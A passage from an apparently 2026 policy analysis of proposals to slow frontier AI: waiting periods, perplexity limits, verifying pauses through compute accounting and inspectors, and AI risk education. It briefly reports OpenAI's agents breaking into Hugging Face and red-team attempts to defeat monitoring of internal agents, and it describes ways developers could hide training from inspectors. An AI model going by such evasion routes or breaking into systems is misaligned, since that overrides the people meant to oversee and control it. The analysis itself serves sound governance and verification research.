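He also wants to let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the federal law. thezvi supports both points but doubts that the first two principles would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. Anthropic already writes one safety document for California law and another for its own policy, so a less scrupulous company could submit a reassuring assessment unrelated to most of its real decisions.

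### What a waiting period would slow

Amodei suggests that the wait last 60 to 90 days at first, and that an agency could extend it substantially. A company could probably still use the new model for alignment, security and safety work. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it helps build the next one.

Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation and then has to wait 75 days, the middle of his range. If it can't start work on the next generation until the wait is over, each generation takes about 258 days instead of 183, and the company completes about seven generations in five years instead of ten.

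However, under Amodei's rule, staff couldn't use the new model for the research but could keep using the previous one. If they work 80% as fast with the older model, they do 60 days' worth of work during the 75-day wait and lose only 15 days. The company then completes 1.85 generations a year, only slightly fewer than before.

The wait has more effect when AI does more of the research and the older model is much worse at research. But it doesn't limit how much better each generation is, how much computing power the company uses or what its human researchers discover. Its effect also depends on the definition of "significantly more capable", since a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

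*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with an AI system only slightly behind the newest.

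Those figures come from one forecasting model and cover only the wait. If they are roughly right, the main benefit of a 60-day wait would be the chance to examine each new model before it influences its successor. Amodei would need his fifth principle, or much longer waits, to gain the year or two he wants.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their own plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's principles. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want limits on how far AI may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

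OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers test it on text it has not seen, record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next, and average −log *p*. This average is the log-perplexity, and undoing the logarithm gives perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

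OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores eight days earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the scores and abilities in the table. The table also shows the typical probability that each score implies for the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
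|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Converse fluently |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason productively in written steps |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction accompanied large changes in ability. Pachocki says nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A perplexity limit would therefore be a precaution against abilities developers have not yet identified.

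Pachocki wants an industry standard for "a first limit on development", which developers could pass only after reaching a concrete achievement, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI thinks that achievement should concern how well people can monitor models. One candidate is a successor to today's monitors, which check the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki considers this urgent because he thinks AI could make a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI's help with alignment will keep up.

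Pachocki concedes that the measure has limitations. The biggest problem for a shared standard is that scores are hard to compare across companies, because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. For example, suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −log *p* of 100. If the first company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second divides it into 125 shorter ones, their models score 1.0 and 0.8. A limit of 0.9 would stop the second company but not the first, although their models are equally good.

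The companies could fix that problem by dividing the total by the number of characters and testing every model on the same passage, which they would have to keep out of everyone's training data. The other main problem is harder to fix, because perplexity covers only pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress, so the other evaluations matter at least as much.

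Still, OpenAI gave its rivals useful information by publishing the scores, whereas signing the 2023 extinction statement had required very little sacrifice from the signatories' companies. OpenAI's plan names no enforcer and leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed people. Altman called the plan a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

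### The China objection

President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might otherwise catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Hot Air adds that Amodei's law would bind only American developers. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese research institutions published a road map towards AI that improves the methods used to build its successors.

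Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protect model weights and research secrets. He would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies could then be more careful without losing their lead.

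Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply more directly in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This argument is somewhat weaker if Amodei's controls work, because developers who can no longer copy American models are less affected when those models improve slowly. But in that case the controls would themselves slow Chinese developers.

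Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he puts China only six to 12 months behind, so a slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed or the export controls widened the gap. The China objection is therefore strong against a long American slowdown that China does not join. It is weak against the 60-day wait, because Gould and Bostock put the wait's effect at about four months, which would fit inside the lead. But four months is much less than Amodei thinks alignment researchers need.

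### Regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which a company bends the rules or the regulator to its own advantage. Hot Air makes a similar charge against the November plan, alleging that most qualified outside auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks the weak point is the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

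The plan includes some protection against both dangers. Evaluators could come from the government, officials would have to follow a defined procedure before blocking a model, and the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company that wanted to control its regulator would also have little reason to let 50 states pass stricter laws.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend. A critic quoted by Hot Air says the company's sample legislation set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ training calculations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. If the critic's account is accurate, the draft would have covered many smaller companies that Amodei says he wants to leave alone, although Congress could easily raise the threshold.

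Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but thinks Anthropic has worked against them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The November principles take the opposite position on both points.

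Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, while Bullock accuses it of lobbying for too little. Bullock offers more specific evidence and has proposed a fair test of his claim. Somebody should write the strong bill that Amodei describes, and Anthropic should then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

### Whether there is any need to slow down

Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented when other executives endorsed Amodei's September plan, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Huang and Amodei had also disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Nvidia sells the kind of chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China, so Huang has a commercial interest in the outcome, though Amodei and Altman do too.

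A good argument against any slowdown is that better models also make people safer. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models. Slowing the frontier would delay both better security tools and the medical advances that Amodei hopes AI will bring.

Amodei can reply that his plan would let companies use new models for safety work during the wait, and that the delay in pretraining freed more of Anthropic's people to make those repairs. METR also found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The disagreement is about whether AI speeds up safety work as much as the work that makes models more capable. If it does, there is less reason to slow down. Pachocki, who can see OpenAI's unpublished research,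 expects AI to speed up safety work less.

### Critics who want a stronger plan

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that developers would still get dangerously close to the full recursive self-improvement Amodei opposes. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams reports that they worry companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

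The best reply to Yoon is that an agency could lengthen the wait and use the fifth principle to stop training altogether. That does not answer Westover and Sheffield, since an agency with unreliable tests would not know when to stop training. Their objection applies less to the waiting period than to the thresholds, because the waiting period would only require officials to judge whether a model was much more capable than the last one, which is easier than judging whether it was safe.

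Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders compared AI development to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should brake hard and not merely slow down. A temporary halt has an advantage over Amodei's plan because it would not depend on anyone's ability to recognise a safe model. But officials would still have to decide which development counted as advanced, and foreign developers could continue.

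Only one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt, his worry about authoritarian states, depends on who else stops. Thezvi therefore asks him whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If Amodei would still refuse, China does not explain his disagreement with the people who want a ban, and the two sides would have to argue about whether safe development is possible.

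### Positions in December 2026

Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan within hours in September, Parekh reports. Google then released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases broke no agreement because the companies had not settled on a limit, and the endorsement alone committed Google to little.

**Microsoft.** Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed the September plan. Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed the White House Accord.

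Meta signed the Accord, and several of its senior researchers signed the July letter. Parekh does not list Mark Zuckerberg among the executives who support Amodei's plan.

**xAI.** Musk supported the plan, though he doubted that research would slow, and xAI signed the Accord.

**China.** The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The hostility is understandable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to restrict its access to chips. Even so, the two governments share at least one worry that an agreement would have to address. China's own AI safety framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI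 incidents.

**Congress.** Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Parekh's follow-up post, also titled *AI* (2026). That may help supporters of stricter rules, but Democrats want different things. The Sanders–Casar bill would halt development, while the main bills under discussion in the autumn required precautions, audits and disclosure. Amodei also wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and export controls, which could advance separately from any limit on American developers. A law slowing those developers would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

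## How anyone could tell that a rival has stopped

In the two-company game, a company will pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause too. Most of the 2026 halts could not have given a rival that much confidence, because the only evidence for each was the company's own account. A lasting agreement would need better evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on the work the companies agreed to stop.

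### What an agreement would need checked

| Work stopped | Evidence of a breach | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| **Large training runs** | Undeclared chips, heavy and steady power use, or computing time missing from the accounts | Splitting the run between sites, or labelling it as other work |
| **Later reinforcement learning** | Training logs, new versions of a model, or what staff say in interviews | It can use fewer chips, and much of it looks like answering customers |
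| **Using new models in research** | Records of who used which model, interviews, or whistleblowers | The chips do the same work for a researcher as for a customer |
| **Release** | The model is on sale | Private supply to a few customers |

Power use alone is weak evidence that a company has paused training. The company still serves its customers, and it can use the freed chips for other work. OpenAI did this when it restricted Astra in August, so an electricity meter would have shown almost no change.

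*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a better method called compute accounting. An inspector counts a company's chips, works out how many chip-hours they could have supplied, and subtracts the chip-hours used for work the company can prove it did. If too few remain for a forbidden training run, the company cannot have done one on those chips. To test the company's logs, the inspector re-runs a sample of the recorded work and checks whether the results match.

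Checking a company's declared chip-hours works well for large training runs, which cannot avoid using a lot of them. It is less useful for checking whether researchers are using a new model, because the company may honestly declare those chip-hours as model use without saying what the model was used for. Inspectors have to get that information from usage records and from people who know what the researchers are doing.

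### Embedded evaluators in practice

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's September plan, can look for that evidence from inside the company.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The evaluators could notice a forbidden training run without access to the architecture if they could see what the chips were doing.

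METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was withheld. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

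A rival would particularly want to know about training and computing power, but Anthropic treats details of both as trade secrets. An evaluator could keep those details secret by publishing only a verdict, for example that the company did no training above an agreed size in a given month. The rival would then have to trust the evaluator.

One reason to trust METR is that it takes no payment for assessing risks. Donors fund it, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But AI companies do give it access to their models and tokens to run them. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, which worries some of the experts Reuters cites.

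Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Banks do not choose their examiners, who report to an authority with legal powers. METR can criticise Anthropic in public but cannot order it to stop a training run.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is probably right about a full audit, but six people might be able to confirm that a company has stopped a few named training runs, which is a much smaller job.

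METR's earlier work shows how much a reviewer depends on the company's cooperation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR still had to take many of the company's claims in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff for its November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the withheld details could help other developers go faster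 (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). thezvi thinks AI companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

METR has reported a shorter exercise at OpenAI, which made the same commitment. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

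METR has also assessed several competitors at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This is encouraging because a coordinated pause would be easier to trust if the same evaluator held every company to the same standard, as Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would.

### Checks between countries

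An evaluator invited by American companies cannot check a Chinese developer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know the answer because China might continue.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

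1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps intercept the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors measure things like power use, which inspectors compare with the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage and protect staff who report breaches.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for breaches independently.

Each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a country that cheated would have to evade them all. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheating countries could evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The last three need little new technology, though whistleblowing and interviews work badly if only a few loyal people know about a breach.

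Governments would also want to protect their secrets from inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to do this. Equipment in a data centre produces short codes that identify the data being processed without revealing its contents. Later, the developer supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected. The codes confirm that it is the same data, a program tests whether the work broke the rules, and the inspectors see only the result.

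According to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a confidential check on private data. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to resist the United States or China.

The estimates of readiness below come mainly from Scher and Thiergart and from Harack and colleagues.

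| Method | Time needed | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspecting declared data centres** | Available now | Many inspectors and intrusive access |
| **Registry of chips and their owners** | Less than a year | Owners may not declare every chip |
| **Whistleblower programmes and interviews** | Less than a year | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
| **Devices added to existing data centres** | Several months to about three years | Building, installing and guarding the devices |
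| **New security features inside chips** | At least two years, and longer to replace old chips | Rivals have to trust the chip's designer and maker |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement because they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that countries will insist on protecting even very sensitive work, which rules out many intrusive inspections. A government wanting an agreement next year would therefore have to let foreign inspectors see more than it would like.

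The total cost is uncertain, and Harack and colleagues leave open how much it would cost to install network devices on a large scale. Inspections need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If no other check is good enough, countries could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because the owners would lose the economic benefits of running their existing models.

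Engineers are testing some of the missing equipment. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and says that another firm, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team trying to defeat its checks (Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*). Amodo also supplied the equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which measured how much current an H200 drew. These tests use far less hardware than a frontier developer's data centre.

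### A training run in numbers

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity in training. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 145 days. A six-week stop would lose computation equal to about 29% of the run.

During those six weeks, the chips could supply about 101 million chip-hours. If the developer could account for 98% of them, the other 2% would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 1% of the planned run. The accounts would therefore be convincing evidence that the developer had stopped the run.

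The same accounts would fail under a stricter agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The unexplained 2% would be enough for about 29 banned rounds of further training.

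The developer could also train at a secret site. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually find sites with the computing power of 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks unremarkable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

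A secret site with 10,000 of the example's chips would need almost four years to complete the planned run, so it would hardly matter in a six-week pause on frontier training. But the same chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit in about three days.

Public concern may help inspectors find secret sites. The draft treaty's designers expect countries to sign only if many people are worried about AI, and in that case some of those who know about a site would probably report it.

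### The overhang objection

Alaga and Schuett worry that developers will save up better methods during a pause and then apply them all at once. This concern is part of the overhang objection, which also covers the chips developers buy during the pause.

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for the same result to a third each year. If research continues during the six-week stop, training becomes about 13% more efficient. The developer can then train a model as capable as the one it planned in about 127 days instead of 145, and finishes 25 days late instead of 42. If it also adds 10,000 chips during the stop, it finishes only 13 days late.

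A longer pause allows a larger jump. After a year, a run of the same size would achieve what had taken three times as much computation. If the developer had also doubled its chips, a run of the same length would achieve what had taken six times as much.

Even so, the developer would not be ahead of where it would have been without the pause. A year of uninterrupted work would have given it at least the same methods and chips, and probably better ones, because new models would have helped with the research. The danger is that safety researchers would face a much stronger model without having studied the ones in between. The pause is still worthwhile if they learn more from the extra time than they would have learned from those models.

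Some evidence from 2026 supports the objection. OpenAI moved computing power from Astra to other models, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that ideas could accumulate quickly. If the example's methods improved twice as fast, or ninefold a year, training would become about 29% more efficient over the six weeks, and the developer would finish only about 10 days late. This is only a rough guide, because METR measured what models could do, not how efficiently they were trained.

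Supporters of a pause can cite the same METR study in reply, because its researchers believe that much of the acceleration comes from AI's help. A pause that also kept new models out of research should therefore slow the accumulation of ideas. If it halved the pace in the example, efficiency would rise by less than 7% in six weeks. None of the 2026 halts was long or broad enough for researchers to measure the effect.

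Developers could also restart in stages, with the first new training runs only slightly larger than the last ones before the pause. Inspectors would then have to keep checking after the pause ended, when companies would be most eager to catch up.

Better methods also make a long pause harder to verify. After two years at the threefold rate, achieving the result of the planned run would take a ninth of the original computation, and the 10,000 chips at the secret site could do it in about 161 days instead of almost four years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for secret sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as computing needs fall. They suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow that fall. But a ban on research would be much harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because people can develop many ideas with small experiments.

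## Mandatory AI risk education, and what warnings do to opinion

Public concern may help inspectors find secret data centres, and supporters of AI risk education hope that teaching will create more of it.

Governments already require a lot of teaching about AI, but most of it is about using AI well. The risks it covers are mainly wrong answers, bias, deepfakes and lost privacy. The main requirements in Europe, China and the United States do not specifically include teaching about the dangers a pause is meant to prevent, such as losing control of AI systems.

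### Four audiences

| Audience | What risk education could cover | Who could require it | Nearest existing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pupils and the public** | How AI can fail or escape control, and why experts disagree about it | Education ministries, states or school districts | AI literacy lessons in schools |
| **Users** | How a product could harm them | Lawmakers, through consumer protection rules | Notices that a chatbot is not a person |
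| **Developers' staff** | Dangerous capabilities, signs of a misbehaving model, and how to report them | Employers or regulators | Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, in part |
| **Officials** | How to judge a developer's safety claims, and when to step in | Governments and legislatures | Article 4 for officials who use AI, and American training for those who buy it |

The first two groups are large, but most of their members have no direct say in what a developer builds. There are far fewer staff and officials, but some of them can report a dangerous experiment, stop it or refuse to run it.

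Even AI experts may have something to learn about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But worried people may read more about the subject, so the survey does not show that a course would change anyone's mind.

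There seem to be few explicit proposals for compulsory AI risk education, and the clearest ones concern pupils and users. In *AI ethics should be mandatory for schoolchildren*, Dabbagh, Earp and colleagues (2024) argue that primary schools should teach AI ethics as they teach languages and mathematics. They want the lessons to suit pupils' ages and to cover technical skill as well as ethics. The paper is an opinion piece, and AI ethics is much broader than the risks of frontier models.

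*The AI Driver's Licence*, an informal post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes licensing people to use AI. It compares this with the licences that protect patients from untrained physicians, though it acknowledges that some licences, such as those for florists, mostly restrict competition and raise prices. A user licence might reduce the harm that careless people do with AI. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because no customer was using them.

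### Staff training under the EU's AI Act

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty. It requires providers and deployers of AI systems to support the AI literacy of their staff and of anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on their behalf. Providers develop AI systems and put them on the market, while deployers use them for anything other than personal purposes. A public authority can be either.

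The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way, along with awareness of AI's "opportunities and risks" and the "possible harm it can cause".

Risk is therefore part of the definition, but the Act does not specify which risks a course should cover, or how much of the course should be about them. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications could teach its staff to spot unfair refusals and leave out everything else. The definition also mentions people affected by AI, such as the loan applicants, but Article 4 does not require the bank to teach them. The bank only has to consider them when deciding what its staff need to know.

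In July 2026 the EU weakened the duty. Organisations previously had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy. Now they have to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether staff knew enough. A company can probably comply with the new wording by offering a suitable course, even if its staff learn little.

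The European Commission proposed removing the duty on organisations and leaving the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty, and the final text follows Parliament's version almost word for word. The Commission must now also publish practical examples of how to comply.

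The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. It adds that AI literacy should be a priority whatever the law requires. But a strict duty would have added little beyond paperwork for organisations that already treated literacy as a priority, and the amendment removes some of the pressure on the rest to start.

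The Act has always had a more important gap for frontier developers, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI has to support the literacy of staff who operate the products it sells in Europe, but Article 4 probably does not cover researchers training its next model. Internal use is less clear, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system within the EU. A new model that helped researchers in a Paris office might be covered, while the same model used in San Francisco would probably not be covered until its release. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened during this kind of pre-release work.

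### Compulsory lessons in China

On 30 November 2026 China's education ministry published a national AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc ban hành 12 tiêu chí định hình năng lực AI* (2026) lists its 12 indicators:

| Area | Indicators |
|---|---|
| **Values** | Putting people at the centre; sustainable development |
| **Knowledge** | Basic principles of AI; AI and the development of society |
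| **Skills** | Defining and breaking down problems; directing AI; judging content; reflecting on practice and improving it |
| **Thinking** | Computational; systems; critical; innovative |

None of the 12 indicators is about risk alone. On a rough count, five could clearly include it: the two on values and those on society, judging content and critical thinking. The other seven are mainly about understanding AI and solving problems with it. The ministry says risk prevention runs through the whole framework, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026).

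In China, primary pupils learn that AI depends on data and can be wrong, and practise finding obvious mistakes in its answers. Older children study AI's social and environmental effects, privacy and intellectual property, and build simple AI agents. In the final stage they cover biased algorithms, information bubbles and deepfakes, according to 72news.ru's *Китай ввел требования по ИИ-грамотности для школьников* (2026), which cites the magazine Sixth Tone.

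These are real risks, and the framework also asks for safe and controllable use, but it discourages strong alarm. A ministry official said the framework would help pupils get past one-sided attitudes to AI, including "fearing it altogether" (quoted in CNA's *‘Tech for good’: China launches nationwide AI education campaign in schools*).

Local authorities have to plan how to teach the framework and include AI literacy when they assess schools and pupils, but schools are not allowed to turn it into a subject for cramming. Some places already had compulsory lessons. Zhejiang province introduced them in 2023, and Jiangsu and Heilongjiang followed in September 2026. In Beijing, every elementary and middle school pupil began learning about AI in autumn 2025. Third graders there learn the basics, fourth graders study data and coding, and fifth graders learn about agents and algorithms, according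 to NPR's *In China, AI is no longer optional for some kids* (2026).

A Beijing teacher told NPR that the lessons would help China compete by providing a future supply of skilled professionals. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) has the same emphasis. It promises AI education at every stage of schooling by 2030, adds AI to teachers' qualifying exams, and plans new courses to train engineers and skilled workers. Compulsory AI education can therefore prepare more people to work in an AI race without making more people critical of it.

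China uses rules as well as lessons to protect children. Its 2025 guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own, according to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025). The lessons may arrive slowly. Wei Yina, a researcher at the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, warned in 2025 that schools lacked AI teachers, resources and standards, and that reaching every school before 2030 would be "no easy feat".

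### American schools and officials

In the United States, states and school districts decide most of what pupils learn. States passed more than a dozen laws on AI and schools in 2026, according to Pluribus News, but many concern guidance or limits on using AI in class rather than lessons about it. Virginia's law, for example, requires the state to issue guidance that covers teacher training, and Maryland's requires the state to offer teachers courses on AI. Utah did add AI literacy to middle school, according to ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026).

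The Arizona Legislature passed a broad mandate, *House Bill 4005* (2026), but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required schools to teach the "ethical, moral and educational uses" of AI to all pupils in grades 3, 6, 8, 10 and 12, starting in 2027–28. An earlier version only required districts to offer the lessons, according to the legislature's summary of the final bill. Even the final version was about good and bad uses of AI, so a school could have complied without discussing whether companies should build more powerful models.

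California's AB 2876 adds AI literacy to the state's guidelines for mathematics, science and history lessons at their next revision. Local News Matters reports that AI literacy here covers how AI works and how to use it, including its "limitations, implications, and ethical considerations". FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a Hawaii bill that would require a six-week course in the last two years of high school, covering machine learning, generative AI, ethics and content tied to state history. Six weeks would leave time for a serious discussion of risk, but ethics is only one of the course's four subjects.

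The federal government mostly encourages AI education. An executive order that President Trump signed in April 2025 created a White House task force on it and a national AI competition for pupils, but did not require schools to teach anything. The AI Training Act of 2022 does require the government to provide staff who buy technology for federal agencies with training on AI's benefits and risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy. This training could help an official avoid buying a biased system, but a regulator deciding whether a frontier model was safe enough to train would need to know much more.

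### Notices on chatbots

The most common mandatory notices are for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Twelve states passed laws on these chatbots in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All these laws require companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Some require a reminder every three hours, and others every hour for minors.

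The notices correct a false belief about what the user is talking to, but do not explain why the difference matters, for example that a chatbot may encourage someone to depend on it. In California, companies must also provide something closer to a warning label, telling users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The state requires the basic notice only where a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human.

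Lawmakers go beyond notices to address the gravest danger these products pose. New York and California require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to refer them to crisis services. Tennessee bans AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises the New York and Tennessee rules. From July 2027, companies in California must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from them, according to a California Assembly analysis. That data could eventually support a more specific warning.

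A notice can help someone decide whether to use a product. It is much less useful against a risk that comes from developing the product, because a person who decides not to use a chatbot is just as exposed to an accident in the developer's laboratory.

### Whether teaching changes conduct

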